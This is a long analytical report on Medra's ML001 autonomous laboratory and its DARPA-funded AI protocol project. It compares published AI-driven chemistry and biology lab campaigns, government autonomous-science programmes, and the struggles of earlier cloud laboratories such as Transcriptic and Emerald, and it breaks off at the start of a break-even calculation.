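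The reaction improved somewhat, but its average yield of 25% is still poor. That can be enough for a medicinal chemist who needs a few milligrams to test. OpenAI does not claim that the method would work in manufacturing.

The baseline is better than Ginkgo's because the chemists ran reactions with and without TEMPO in the same laboratory. They also repeated the reactions by hand at a normal laboratory scale for 14 pairs of starting materials. TEMPO raised the yield for 11 pairs and more than doubled it for eight. If TEMPO had no effect and each yield were equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more would rise only about 3% of the time. Together with the thousands of small reactions, this makes a real effect very likely.

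The project is also the better evidence of discovery, though GPT-5.4 didn't predict the result. Jastrzebski, who led the work at Molecule.one, writes in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like* that the model doubted TEMPO would help. Chemists already used TEMPO to test whether a Chan–Lam reaction involves unpaired electrons, and GPT-5.4 chose it for the same purpose. TEMPO was included because the experiment had room for doubtful ideas, and Jastrzebski thinks the model would probably have dropped it if fewer reactions had been available.

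A human chemist with the same robots and the same ten oxidants would also have found the effect. GPT-5.4 contributed the idea of trying this group of oxidants in this version of the reaction, a combination that four outside experts agreed was new. The experts may be right that chemists had overlooked it, but the project doesn't show how often the model produces ideas that good. The model generated thousands of ideas, and people chose four to test. The laboratory results supported three and ruled out one. That is a high success rate for research proposals, but it reflects the model, its ranking system and the chemists' judgement together.

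The model's explanations were less convincing than its suggestions. Jastrzebski says its reasoning about how the reaction works was sometimes unclear or simplistic. OpenAI says chemists still need to work out why TEMPO helps.

The project's timing bears on Medra's argument that testing is the bottleneck. Molecule.one (2025) said in October 2025 that its laboratory was running 12,000 reactions a week. At that rate, all 10,080 reactions would take less than six days, but the project took three months from the first prompt to the outside review. Most of the time must have gone on choosing ideas, preparing chemicals, analysing data and repeating reactions by hand, and this work starts to limit the pace once a laboratory can run reactions so quickly.

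### Gemini 4 and the ingredients that would not mix

Molecule.one repeated the exercise with Google in October 2026, using the Gemini 4 Argon model, but this time the first round failed, according to a Ukrainian news report by Syzov (Сизов, 2026), *Нове відкриття в хімії, засноване на штучному інтелекті*.

The chemists gave broad guidance, such as looking at promising new reagents and doing everything in a single vessel. Within three days, Gemini and Maria had proposed a way to join two common types of molecule with a bond between carbon atoms, by removing a nitrogen atom that held the pieces together. This kind of change is difficult and very useful. Chemists call it skeletal editing because it alters a molecule's frame and leaves the rest alone.

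Maria planned 384 experiments in half an hour, chemists adjusted the plan, and the robots ran it two days later. The analysis took another six days. Some expected intermediates had formed, but the nitrogen was still there. Chemists then ran their own tests and found that two ingredients used in nearly all the experiments were incompatible, which neither the people nor the AI system had noticed beforehand. One experiment that happened to leave out one of the two worked.

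The chemists ran a few more experiments by hand and told the system to replace the ingredient. In the next round, 37 of 96 experiments succeeded, and in one of the last runs, six of seven did. By 1 November, the team had shown that the reaction works with a wide range of starting materials. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* gives the total time as 31 days.

The new reaction is an achievement, and the idea came from the AI system. According to *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI*, most of the reaction's products don't appear in two large catalogues of molecules, although the catalogues may include close relatives. A good idea can matter more than a large number of reactions. The project used fewer than 500 experiments in the rounds that Syzov describes, about a twentieth as many as the TEMPO project.

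But when the experiments didn't work, people rather than the system found out why, and that is the part of the job that matters most for Medra's product. Nearly all of the 384 experiments shared the same flaw, which made them much less informative than they looked. A few trial reactions might have exposed it before the robots filled the plate. The chemists also found that the system had misread some of the papers it cited. They think that more computing power would fix some of its weaknesses, but that the agents also need work.

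### What about antibodies?

Cell-free synthesis and Chan–Lam coupling suit a closed loop because the quantity the robots measure is very close to the one people care about. Antibody work suits it less well because binding is only one of several properties a medicine needs, and each round takes longer.

In each round, the laboratory has to make the new antibodies before it can test them, and the results guide the next designs. Faster robots shorten only the bench work that people would otherwise do, but cells still take just as long to produce an antibody.

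Amazon's cloud business, AWS, reports the largest numbers. It says that agents on its Amazon Bio Discovery service designed nearly 300,000 antibodies and that 100,000 of them went to a laboratory for testing. Results return to the software, so in principle this is a closed loop on a very large scale. Designing and ordering that many antibodies shows that the software connects to the laboratory reliably, but AWS gives no binding results to show whether the designs were any good.

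Suppose an AI agent tests 1,000 antibodies in the first round and 20 bind, then tests 1,000 in the second and 100 bind. The rate has risen from 2% to 10%, but the second set may be close copies of the first 20. A laboratory could check whether the agent did more than copy by giving some of the second-round wells to variants that a simple program made from the same 20 antibodies. If 9% of those variants also bound, the agent would have added very little.

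Medra could run a test like this at ML001 with only two or three plates. The results would help customers who want to know whether the AI Experimentalist is worth paying for on top of the robots.

### The A-Lab and its new materials

A claim of discovery also depends on correctly identifying what the robots made, which was the subject of the best-known dispute about an autonomous laboratory, Berkeley's A-Lab.

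Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues described the A-Lab in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (*Nature*, November 2023). They started with compounds that computers had predicted to be stable. Software proposed a recipe for each, based on published recipes for similar materials. Robots mixed the powders, baked them in a furnace and put the product into an X-ray machine. If the product contained too little of the target, a second program suggested another recipe. They reported that the laboratory had made 41 of 58 targets in 17 days.

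Crystals scatter X-rays at angles that depend on how their atoms are arranged, producing a pattern of peaks. The A-Lab's software compared the measured pattern with the one expected from the predicted compound. This works well when the candidates have very different patterns, but badly when a known material has nearly the same pattern as the new one.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues checked the A-Lab's data and concluded that it had not made any new materials. Some of the software's matches were too poor for a specialist to accept. Another problem was disorder. A predicted compound might have two metals, each in its own fixed places in the crystal, but in a real sample the two metals may be scattered at random over the same places. The critics argued that about two thirds of the supposed successes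 were probably disordered materials that chemists already knew about.

The Berkeley team replied that it had wanted to show what an autonomous laboratory can do, and accepted that a human expert could have analysed the patterns better. Syzov now gives the A-Lab's result as 36 of 57 targets, so the team seems to have revised its count.

The robots mixed, heated and measured powders for 17 days with little help, which is good evidence of reliability, and the dispute mostly did not undermine that work. The claim of discovery did not hold up, at least in its original form. The error was particularly dangerous for a closed loop because the same software judged the results and chose the next experiment, so if it accepted the wrong material as a success, it would stop looking for the right one.

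An antibody laboratory could make the same mistake if its software counted sticky antibodies as successes and then designed more like them. Its results would appear to improve steadily while the antibodies got worse.

Later projects have been more careful about identifying what they made. Molecule.one's chemists repeated reactions by hand and showed the results to outside experts before announcing them. Google's Co-Scientist, a group of AI agents that proposes hypotheses and now also plans experiments, is a closer comparison because it also made a material. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, Schmidgall, Zhu and colleagues (2026) connected Co-Scientist to a semi-automated reactor to find a safer way to make MXenes, sheets of material only a few atoms thick. The usual method involves etching with hazardous chemicals.

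The reactor produced a layered material that resembles the target. TechFeed reports that this took 25 rounds of human feedback and that the atomic structure has not yet been confirmed. The result is modest, and the team has described it accurately. TechFeed also reports that people led the materials work and shared the biology work with the system, which worked alone only in computer science, where there is no wet lab.

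### Are these results still anecdotes?

Zitnik's complaint that such loops are often anecdotal applies only partly to the Ginkgo and Molecule.one campaigns. The teams published how many experiments they ran, what they measured and what went wrong, and anyone with the right equipment could try to repeat the work.

Still, each campaign was run only once, so a success doesn't show how often the same system would succeed if it started again with the same goal. Companies also have little reason to publicise failed attempts. The closest figure to a success rate comes from Molecule.one, which found support for three of the four proposals it has analysed so far and is still analysing three others.

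*AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories* (Coley, 2026) describes molecular discovery as a search in which chemists design candidates, test them, learn from the results and repeat. A search is easy to score if someone else searches the same space with the same budget. Yeow, Xiao and colleagues made this comparison in their catalyst experiment, and the chemists beat the language model. The test was small and models have improved, but the larger campaigns leave open how their systems would compare with chemists on equal terms.

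Success in one kind of experiment may not predict success in another, either. *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (2026) argues that a benchmark can help qualify an agent to operate a microscope for the tasks the benchmark covers, but not necessarily for new ones. This is a serious problem for Medra because most of its customers bring requests that are new to the company. A customer with a gene-editing experiment, for example, could not rely on a good result from an antibody assay.

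The strongest campaigns are in chemistry and in a mixture that contains no living cells, whereas Zitnik was writing about biomedicine, where a cell may respond differently from one week to the next. None of the campaigns above tests an AI system under those conditions. They make it quite believable that the AI Experimentalist could tune a binding assay, since that task has a clear number to improve. They offer much less evidence that it could work out, with minimal human intervention, why a cell experiment has failed.

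The table compares the systems, with the achievement that each one's published evidence best supports.

| System | Goal | Size of the campaign | What people did | Result | Compared with | Best supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Experimentalist, Medra | Customers' own goals | Not published | Set goals, loaded supplies | No measured result published | – | Nothing yet |
| GPT-5, Ginkgo | Cheaper cell-free protein | 6 rounds, 480 plates | Wrote robot instructions, improved DNA and lysate, prepared and loaded supplies | $422 a gram, down 40% | Published figure of $698 | Optimisation |
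| GPT-5.4 and Maria | Better Chan–Lam coupling | 2 rounds, 10,080 reactions | Steered the model, chose proposals, corrected plans, repeated reactions by hand | Average yield up from 16.6% to 25.2% | Same reaction without TEMPO | Optimisation and discovery |
| Gemini 4 and Maria | New one-vessel reaction | 384 experiments, then 96, then smaller runs | Adjusted plans, found the cause of the failure | New reaction, 37 successes in 96 | The failed first round | Discovery, with human diagnosis |
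| Co-Scientist, Google | Safer route to MXenes | 25 rounds of human feedback | Led the work | Layered material, atomic structure unconfirmed | Known structure of MXenes | Nothing conclusive yet |
| A-Lab, Berkeley | Predicted new materials | 58 targets in 17 days | Set up the laboratory and the list of targets | 41 at first, later given as 36 of 57; critics dispute that any were new | Predicted X-ray patterns | Reliability |

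## What is DARPA paying for?

Medra's project with DARPA aims to better translate goals and written protocols into experiments that robots can run. The work takes place in ML001 and uses the AI Experimentalist. Almost everything known about the project comes from Medra's own June release, but the project could eventually produce some of the performance figures that the company hasn't published.

Medra hasn't disclosed the amount or length of the funding, which DARPA programme it comes from, or who manages the project at the agency. DARPA doesn't seem to have published anything about it.

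DARPA's role is also a little unclear. Medra lists the agency among the closed-beta users of its platform, which makes DARPA the first publicly named collaborator at ML001. But DARPA may only be paying Medra to improve the software, with no samples of its own to test, unlike a drug company that uses ML001 to learn about its antibodies. If so, the project shows that DARPA is interested in the technology, but not that it needs the laboratory's services.

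### An earlier attempt at the same problem

DARPA has paid for this kind of translation before. Its *Synergistic Discovery and Design* (November 2016) announced a programme of the same name, known as SD2. The programme was meant for fields such as synthetic biology, the redesign of living cells, where scientists lack a complete model of what they are trying to change. About 100 researchers at more than 20 organisations designed proteins, built genetic circuits in yeast and bacteria, and looked for ways to grow perovskites, a family of crystals. Ginkgo and Transcriptic, which ran a laboratory that customers could use remotely, won a joint contract, according to Technology Networks' *Cloud Robotics Advances Data in Biological Research*.

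SD2 split up work that a single research group usually does. One team designed an experiment, another organisation's laboratory ran it, and a third group analysed the data, so a protocol that was clear to its author could confuse the other groups.

The participants first tried to build a single tool that would read any written synthetic biology protocol and translate it for any of several laboratories. This is very close to what Medra says it is now doing for DARPA. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2022), who worked on the programme, recall in *Collaborative methods to enhance reproducibility and accelerate discovery* that the participants gave up because reconciling the methods, materials and vocabulary of more than a dozen organisations took too much time and money.

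Instead, they asked scientists to write in a slightly more structured way. *Intent Parser* (Nguyen, Walczak and colleagues, 2021) describes the tool that made this possible. A scientist wrote the request in Google Docs, with the reasoning in ordinary prose and the conditions in tables. The software generated blank tables from a list of what each laboratory could do. It then linked each name in the tables to an entry in a shared database, so that "ara" and "A+" both referred to the sugar arabinose. If it didn't recognise a name, it prompted the scientist. Finally, it converted the completed request into a file that the laboratory's software could read.

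Suppose a scientist wants to grow two strains of yeast in three liquids, each at five concentrations of arabinose, which makes 30 combinations. If the request calls the strains X and Y, and neither name is in the database, the software rejects the request before anyone prepares a plate. A language model might guess which strains the scientist meant, which would be quicker, but a wrong guess could spoil all 30 combinations.

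In 18 months, 13 people used Intent Parser to submit 69 requests, which led to 181 runs and 80,208 samples. The first three protocols took just over two weeks each, on average, to get ready. After the developers adopted a common format for describing what laboratories offered, they added 18 more with no significant delay. But the 181 runs used only four protocols, so SD2 mostly repeated a few experiments under different conditions. Medra has the opposite problem, since most of its customers bring something new.

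### How much time SD2 saved

Translation accounted for only part of the saving. *Round Trip* (Bryce, Goldman and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger system that connected the requests to the laboratories and the laboratories to the analysis. By their estimates, a new experiment had previously taken four to six weeks to plan, about a week to run in the laboratory, and another four to nine weeks to analyze and present. The system cut the planning and analysis to 8–10 hours, and the number of people needed for each research problem from about ten to three.

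The laboratory work still took about a week, so the whole cycle shrank from between 9 and 16 weeks to a little over one. Laboratory work then took up about 95% of the cycle. Faster robots would have made little difference at the start of SD2, but by the end they could have shortened the cycle considerably. This supports Medra's decision to develop the planning software and the robots together.

Leins and colleagues report that SD2 enabled its teams to design or discover 12 times as many things, work 10 times as fast and produce nearly 4 times as much per person. These figures are less reliable than they look because analysts combined very different measurements from the teams themselves and compared them with an estimate of performance before the programme. No control group worked on the same problems without SD2's tools.

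The participants had hoped to automate the full cycle of designing, building, testing and learning, but found this too risky while the methods were still changing. They recommended "islands of automation" among manual tasks. Scientists often tried a protocol by hand before sending it to robots, which could quickly repeat a mistake many times. *An Adaptive Pipeline From Scientific Data to Models* describes how a Duke University team had to add data from manual bench experiments because SD2's automated laboratories couldn't produce all the data the programme needed.

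Leins and colleagues give mixing a sample on a vortex mixer as one example of a step that an automated laboratory might lack the equipment for. At Medra, vortexing was the extra step that rescued the customer's antibodies. A robot arm that can use an ordinary vortex mixer would remove this obstacle, and language models have made it much easier to interpret prose. DARPA therefore has good reasons to try again, even though the first attempt at a general translator failed.

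### From hypotheses to data

In 2023, DARPA turned to an earlier stage of research and asked for an AI "autonomous scientist" that could come up with hypotheses and doubt them. DARPA's *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery* explains that people had to build each field's background knowledge into AI systems by hand, which took time and limited the systems' creativity. DARPA wanted an agent that could work out this knowledge for itself.

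Alvaro Velasquez, who managed the effort, compared the agent to tools that help programmers write code. He said it was "not meant to replace the human scientist", according to Washington Technology's *Inside DARPA’s search for an 'autonomous scientist' to support its researchers*. The target was at least a tenfold improvement in both speed and the size of problem the system could handle. His example was protein folding, which a computer can work on without a laboratory.

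Generating more hypotheses helps only if someone can test them or weed them out. For another DARPA project, the Georgia Tech Research Institute built FARSCAPE, an AI program that judges whether scientific and technical claims are feasible. The institute suggests using it to cut a long list of hypotheses to a number that robotic laboratories can test.

In September 2024, DARPA's Biological Technologies Office (BTO) issued a call closer to Medra's kind of work, named AI BTO. One of the call's five topics was autonomous science. DARPA's *Strategic Catalyst Announcement for AI BTO* (2024) asked for ways to produce at least a thousand times more data than standard techniques, and ideally a million times more.

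A thousandfold increase is difficult to get from robot arms alone. A technician works perhaps 40 hours a week, while an arm can work all 168. A hundred arms that matched the technician's pace and never stopped would produce about 420 times as much data. Going further would also require faster methods, such as machines that fill hundreds of wells at a time or chips that test many molecules at once.

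The awards were small for such an ambitious goal. Each winner could receive $100,000, $200,000 or $300,000 for up to six months, with no profit allowed. DARPA had set aside $4.5 million but ended up giving $6.3 million to 42 projects, an average of $150,000, after 77 teams had presented their ideas over two days in December. DARPA (2024) lists four winners in autonomous science:

- Aptima, which had also worked on SD2
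- Avery Digital Data
- Cerillo
- Pangio Biosystems

The winners kept ownership of their data and inventions, but had to give DARPA all the data they produced, including negative results. The government received "limited rights", which one of DARPA's model agreements defines as the right to use and share data within the government. A company could therefore sell what it had learned, while government scientists could use the data without buying it. DARPA planned no specific follow-on, though it could extend a promising project.

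Rights to the results also matter for Medra, which wants to learn from every experiment its robots run. Medra hasn't released the terms of its agreement. If the agreement resembles those of AI BTO, the company keeps the results but has to share them with the government.

### The questions DARPA asked in June 2026

On 23 June 2026, the day before Medra's announcement, BTO published a request for information titled "Advancing Autonomous Science for Biological Applications". Agencies use such requests to gather advice before deciding what to fund. Companies, universities and government laboratories had until 22 July to send up to three pages of technical ideas. The table draws on Apadula and Levin's *DARPA Autonomous Science for Biological Applications RFI*, a summary from a consultancy that helps companies win federal funding. The last column gives the most likely reason for each question.

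| Area | What DARPA asked about | What seems to be unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| State of the art | Tools that work across many kinds of experiment, and measures such as throughput, reproducibility, power use, continuous running time and cost per assay | How to compare one autonomous laboratory with another |
| Bottlenecks | Obstacles to creating new workflows and exchanging data and protocols | How to move an experiment between laboratories without redoing the preparation |
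| Applications | Problems of national interest that conventional methods can't solve | What an autonomous laboratory can do that people can't |
| Safety and security | Risks, current safeguards, and ways to trace and verify what a laboratory does | How to know that a run is safe before it starts |
| People and AI together | Evidence that a mixed team does better than people or machines alone | How much autonomy is actually useful |

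In its question about applications, DARPA wanted examples of work that more technicians couldn't do. Apadula and Levin write that the field is still looking for uses that show a unique advantage over conventional methods. A laboratory that screens antibodies twice as fast as technicians is useful, but a drug company could get the same result by hiring more technicians.

Medra could answer the question about measurement by running the same binding test at ML001 for a month and reporting how many plates it completed, how closely repeated samples agreed, how long the robots ran between interruptions and what each result cost. The DARPA project would be a good opportunity to collect these figures.

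The request can't be the source of Medra's award, because the project had already begun a month before responses were due. DARPA doesn't seem to have announced a programme based on those responses. Two other calls are unlikely sources. Medra wasn't among the AI BTO winners, and DARPA's April call for research on the mathematics of scientific discovery by groups of AI agents (DARPA, 2026) closed only eight days before Medra's announcement.

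BTO's general call for biology research, *Biological Technologies*, is a better candidate because it accepted proposals on a rolling basis until 30 September 2026. It also covered almost any biological technology that might help protect American forces, so Medra's work could have qualified. But there is no evidence that Medra applied, and DARPA has other ways to make an award.

### Why a defence agency funds biology

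Soldiers can be exposed to diseases, poisons and biological weapons that have no treatment. BTO's mission includes medical countermeasures, the military's term for drugs and vaccines against such threats. Drug companies have little reason to develop a medicine that may never be needed, so the government often has to pay for the early work. A laboratory that can switch quickly from one target to another would suit this work better than one built to make a single product.

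Supply is another concern. If the only factory that makes an essential drug closes or is in a hostile country, troops may run out. BTO's interests include "distributed forward manufacturing", which means making supplies near the people who use them. Robots could help find a cell or an enzyme that makes the drug efficiently, and exact protocols could help a second factory copy the process. ML001 tests molecules but doesn't manufacture medicines, so it could contribute only to the research.

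The case for translation software is strongest in an emergency. Suppose a new virus appears and scientists have 50,000 candidate antibodies to test. One laboratory testing 1,000 a day would need 50 days. Five such laboratories could finish in 10 days if they all started immediately.

But the other four would first have to adapt the protocol to their own machines. If that took 17 days, about the average for SD2's first three protocols, the first laboratory would have tested 17,000 antibodies by then. All five would need almost seven more days to finish, for a total of about 24. If adapting the protocol took more than 50 days, the extra laboratories would not help. Software that let all five laboratories run the protocol on the first day would save about two weeks compared with SD2's pace, even if the robots worked no faster.

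Medra's project, as described, would have to go further to achieve this. It takes place inside ML001, where Medra chose the gripper, the cameras and the control software, and the release doesn't mention other laboratories. A protocol that runs well there might still need a lot of work before Ginkgo's carts or a university's liquid handler could run it. Even after a successful screen, an antibody would still have to be manufactured and tested in patients, which is slower work.

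### What the health and energy agencies want

The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds risky medical research much as DARPA funds defence research, has a broader plan. Its Intelligent Generator of Research (IGoR) is meant to help researchers produce validated knowledge at least ten times faster. ARPA-H's *Program and Technical Description* divides it into four parts:

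- computer models of complex diseases, which record what causes what
- AI software that finds gaps in those models and designs experiments to fill them
- protocols that any qualified laboratory can carry out
- a marketplace of approved laboratories that run the experiments and return the data

The protocols have layers that separate an experiment's purpose from the machines that perform it. For an antibody test, the top layer would specify which antibodies to compare and how reliable the answer must be. The next would list the mixing, waiting and washing steps. A calibration layer would make readings from different laboratories' instruments comparable, and the lowest layer would hold the commands for each machine. If a laboratory bought a new plate washer, only the lowest layers should need to change.

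Problems like the binding test are much less relevant to IGoR. ARPA-H excludes "creating a better binder to a known drug target" because the goal is too well defined. It wants applicants to find the targets, in diseases that have many causes and change over time. It also warns that a language model that only suggests experiments and sends them to a robot laboratory will not qualify. In ARPA-H's view, existing systems of that kind mostly improve one number with one type of measurement. That description fits the published campaigns at Ginkgo and Molecule.one fairly well.

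ARPA-H requires more human control than Medra describes for its own product. IGoR's software may debate and plan by itself, but a researcher must approve any step that commits resources, such as ordering an experiment. Medra promises that scientists will stay in control of the research goals, but its software could still be free to order many experiments toward one goal. ML001 might become one of IGoR's approved laboratories if Medra accepted a shared protocol format.

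The closest public match to Medra's work for DARPA is a Carnegie Mellon University project in the Genesis Mission, a national effort led by the Energy Department to combine AI, supercomputers and scientific instruments. *Connecting Autonomous Laboratories to Speed Scientific Advancement* describes AI agents that will write instructions for robots in laboratories with different equipment, and practise on virtual copies of the equipment before using the real machines. The university will demonstrate the agents in its own laboratory and test them at Argonne and Lawrence Livermore national laboratories. Success would show that the agents can adapt to several laboratories, which Medra's project inside ML001 may not show.

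The Department of Energy also supports OPAL, which links autonomous biology laboratories at Argonne, Berkeley, Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest. Argonne National Laboratory's *Orchestrated Platform for Autonomous Laboratories* describes agents that design proteins, turn the designs into laboratory plans and learn from the results, while humanoid robots do the bench work. This overlaps with what Medra sells, although OPAL also aims to help plants extract valuable minerals from soil. In October 2026, the department added four more projects in robotics for autonomous science, according to *DOE Announces Four National Laboratory-Led Selections to Advance Robotics and Automation* (2026).

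| Effort | Funder | Aim | Where the experiments run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medra's project | DARPA | Turn goals and written protocols into runnable experiments | ML001 |
| SD2 (complete) | DARPA | Speed up discovery where scientists lack full models | Several laboratories |
| AI BTO, autonomous science | DARPA, with support from ARPA-H | At least 1,000 times more data | Chosen by each winner |
| IGoR | ARPA-H | Validated knowledge on complex diseases, 10 times faster | A marketplace of approved laboratories |
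| Carnegie Mellon's Genesis project | Energy Department | Agents that write robot instructions for different laboratories | One university and two national laboratories |
| OPAL | Energy Department | Linked laboratories for biology and biotechnology | Four national laboratories |

The budgets can't be compared because AI BTO's $6.3 million is public, but Medra's award is undisclosed and neither Carnegie Mellon nor Argonne gives a figure for its project. Medra does have publicly funded competitors, and some of them are working on moving experiments between laboratories, which could make any single company's robots easier to replace.

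### How much an award proves

Medra's DARPA award is some evidence that its project has merit, because the agency's reviewers have likely looked at technical details that Medra hasn't published. In AI BTO, for example, they judged whether the science was sound, how large the improvement would be and why the approach was better than the alternatives. If they judged Medra's proposal in a similar way, they presumably found it plausible and ambitious.

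They may also have expected it to fail, since BTO describes its investments as extremely high-risk and says it doesn't fund incremental development. So the award suggests that turning written protocols into experiments was still a hard problem in 2026, at least for the range of experiments DARPA cares about. That fits the evidence from published translation systems, which do well on familiar tests but worse when a request leaves out something important.

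"DARPA-funded" can also mean very different amounts of money. SD2 supported more than 20 organisations for four years, while an AI BTO winner might get $100,000 for a few months. If Medra received AI BTO's maximum of $300,000, the award would be less than half a percent of the $63 million it has raised from investors, and the project would matter more to its reputation than to its finances.

An award also doesn't mean that the armed forces will buy the product. SD2 finished with working software, much of it free for anyone to use, but DARPA didn't pay for outreach after the programme ended. Leins and colleagues warned that training and maintenance would need a permanent institution or another long-term source of money. Medra may do better here, because a company with paying customers has a reason to maintain its software after the grant runs out.

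The most useful result Medra could publish from the project is how long it takes to get from a written protocol the system has never seen to a first successful run, and how many hours engineers spent helping. SD2 took about two weeks for a new protocol, which is a rough benchmark because its laboratories, experiments and definition of success were different. A median of two days across 50 varied protocols, including failures, would be strong evidence that the translation works.

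## Who would use ML001, and why did earlier laboratories for hire struggle?

Apart from DARPA, the partners Medra has named mostly work on new medicines. The best known is Genentech. In December 2025, SiliconANGLE listed two other users, Addition Therapeutics and Cultivarium. That September, Medra had published case studies of its work with Addition and with Lila, which is also one of its main rivals.

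It is less clear who uses ML001. Core Memory reported that five customers had experiments scheduled when the laboratory opened, but didn't name them. A week later Giguère wrote that the laboratory was already running work with Genentech. But Medra didn't mention Genentech in its June announcement, and Genentech can also use Medra's robots on its own premises.

HLTH's *Medra Raises $52M, Partners With Genentech* (2025) reports that Medra has agreed to connect its robots to Genentech's prediction models and its laboratory information management system, a database that tracks every sample. Suppose one of the models predicts that 200 versions of an antibody will bind a target. The robots could look up which tube holds which version and record each result under the same sample number. The model could then learn from both the failures and the successes and propose another 200. Lee complained in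 Medra's funding release that drug companies run millions of experiments but can't reuse most of the data or feed it back into AI.

In this arrangement, Genentech uses its models to choose the molecules, so it might mainly want Medra's robots and its help with tuning tests, and have little use for the AI Experimentalist's scientific ideas. A small company without such models would have more reason to buy the whole platform.

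### A TSMC for biology

Lee, who grew up in Taiwan, compares Medra with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for firms that design them. A drug company could design molecules and have Medra test them, without building its own laboratory. Medra doesn't plan to develop drugs itself, so customers can show it their work without directly helping a competitor.

Lee also calls Medra a "data foundry", according to TBPN Digest, because customers could use its results to train their own biology models. She has said that scientific models need 1,000 times more training data to match today's general-purpose models. Medra's example is AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding model, which learned from protein structures that scientists had collected over nearly 50 years. Medra says this was only 0.3% as much data as the largest AI models are trained on. But AlphaFold2 still worked extremely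 well, so the right measurements can matter more than the amount of data.

The comparison with TSMC is weakest on repetition. TSMC can spread the cost of developing its manufacturing process over many customers because chip designers adapt their designs to it, whereas Medra adapts its process to each customer.

Customers own their sequences, targets and drug candidates, but Medra keeps what it learns about doing the work and hopes to reuse those techniques. Suppose one company pays for three weeks of tuning, and Medra learns that a certain type of antibody needs 30 seconds of hard mixing. A competitor with a similar antibody could then have a working test on its first day. The first company may itself have benefited from what Medra learned with earlier customers, but a large company with skilled assay developers would probably teach Medra more than it learned in return.

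Settings can also hint at what a customer is working on, for example when only one unusual family of proteins needs a particular treatment. Medra hasn't published its contracts, so it isn't clear whether it can use one customer's settings for a direct competitor, or whether it receives the robots' logs from laboratories on customers' premises. Medra takes a risk too. If the lessons don't carry over from one antibody to the next, it will have given up any claim to the molecules in return for very little.

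Earlier laboratories for hire made privacy a selling point. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) explained that scientists have to describe their experiments when they hire a contract research organisation, a company that runs experiments for clients. The operator of a remotely controlled laboratory, by contrast, doesn't necessarily know what its customers are running. Medra would find this privacy hard to offer, because its software needs information about a test's purpose to work out why the test failed.

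### What Transcriptic and Emerald sold

Max Hodak, who later co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, started Transcriptic in 2012 as a cloud laboratory, an automated laboratory that customers use remotely. Customers described their experiments in a structured format on a website, and robots carried them out with some help from people. Emerald Cloud Lab, which the drug company Emerald Therapeutics spun out in 2016, was a similar service. It offered sample preparation, biological tests, imaging, and DNA and peptide synthesis, according to the Royal Society of Biology's *What are Cloud Labs?*.

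The Guardian reported in 2022 that, in theory, anyone with a laptop and a credit card could "pay and play" with the equipment of a world-class laboratory. Emerald's chief executive, Brian Frezza, said that its most experienced users did the work of 10 scientists.

The average experiment at Emerald cost only $25 in 2019, and cloud laboratories charged about half as much as a conventional contract research organisation, but Emerald sells subscriptions based on how many processes a customer can run at once. In a discussion titled *What's holding back outsourcing to cloud labs?*, someone running a small non-profit laboratory put the cheapest rate at $24,000 a month, and the rate with monthly billing and some tutoring at almost $49,000. A bench with standard equipment in Cambridge, Massachusetts, cost $3,000 to $4,000.

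A customer paying $24,000 a month would have to run 960 experiments a month to bring the cost down to $25 each. The two prices may not come from the same year, but at that volume a subscription suits a drug company better than a small laboratory. Most of Transcriptic's clients in 2019 were large drug companies.

Customers also had to do a lot of the work themselves. Frezza said new users needed about 10 experiments before programming one felt easier than doing it by hand. Keoni Gandall, a biotechnology founder, recalled having to buy an enzyme from a supplier, ship it to Transcriptic, pay to have it moved into different tubes, and then set up the rest of the procedure. By that point, he might as well have done the experiment himself. Brian Naughton, who used Transcriptic to make a protein in 2016, found it difficult and expensive to tell his own mistakes from the laboratory's.

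*Heuristics for lab robotics and where its future may go* includes both accounts. Mahajan also reports there that automation engineers see no massive difference between the machines of that time and today's, so better robots alone would probably not have saved the first cloud laboratories. One explanation, from the investor Shelby Newsad, is that these laboratories tried to do everything and never made any single job easy enough.

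Plasmidsaurus took the opposite approach. It began with one service, sequencing plasmids, the small rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes. Customers mail in a tube and get the sequence back, without having to program robots. An academic laboratory manager who commented on Mahajan's essay said that Plasmidsaurus had completely replaced the university's own sequencing service because it was cheaper and faster. The company has since added other kinds of sequencing, one at a time.

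Other scientists wanted to outsource only the routine steps and do the rest in their own labs. According to erikaaldendeb's *Automation is coming to life science*, cloud laboratories often resisted this because they thought partial use would never make financial sense for the customer.

### Where the cloud laboratories are now

Transcriptic moved steadily closer to the big drug companies:

- In July 2018, Eli Lilly chose it to run a robotic laboratory in San Diego.
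- In June 2019, it merged with 3Scan, an automated microscopy company, to form Strateos.
- In January 2020, Lilly and Strateos launched the San Diego laboratory, which Eli Lilly said would combine the design, making and testing of possible drugs.
- In June 2021, Strateos raised $56 million, according to Strateos' *News and Media*. It had two laboratories with more than 200 instruments.
- In April 2023, Strateos announced that it would concentrate on building private automated laboratories at customers' sites, because that was what drug companies wanted.

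Mahajan says Strateos folded later that year. LabCritics' *Ginkgo Bioworks Takes a Step Closer to Experiments-as-a-Service with AI Integration* describes its laboratories in the present tense, but the April announcement makes it fairly clear that renting out a shared laboratory had not worked well enough.

Lilly's laboratory also left San Diego. Four years after the launch, Lilly sold most of it to Arctoris, a contract research organisation that moved the robots to Oxford, according to Fierce Biotech's *Eli Lilly sells Life Sciences Studio lab to Arctoris*. The robots were still worth buying for Arctoris, which sells finished results and expected the equipment to shorten its clients' projects.

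Emerald, now in Austin, Texas, was still offering its service in 2026, but it is far from the laboratory for everyone that its founders described. Mahajan reports that its staff held steady at about 170 over two years and that new customers have to contact the company before they can run anything.

Medra's software could fix two of the problems that put customers off. They wouldn't have to learn a programming language, and the robots' records of every movement could help show whether a failure came from the protocol or the laboratory. But they would still have to get their samples to ML001 or pay for robots on site. Medra started with equipment for customers' own laboratories and opened ML001 only in 2026, whereas Strateos started with its own laboratory and later moved to customers' sites. The on-site business could become expensive if each customer needs its own team of engineers, as Lee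 warned in 2023.

### How many runs make a robot worthwhile?

Mahajan thinks few protocols run often enough to repay the work of automating them. The break-even point is easy to calculate:

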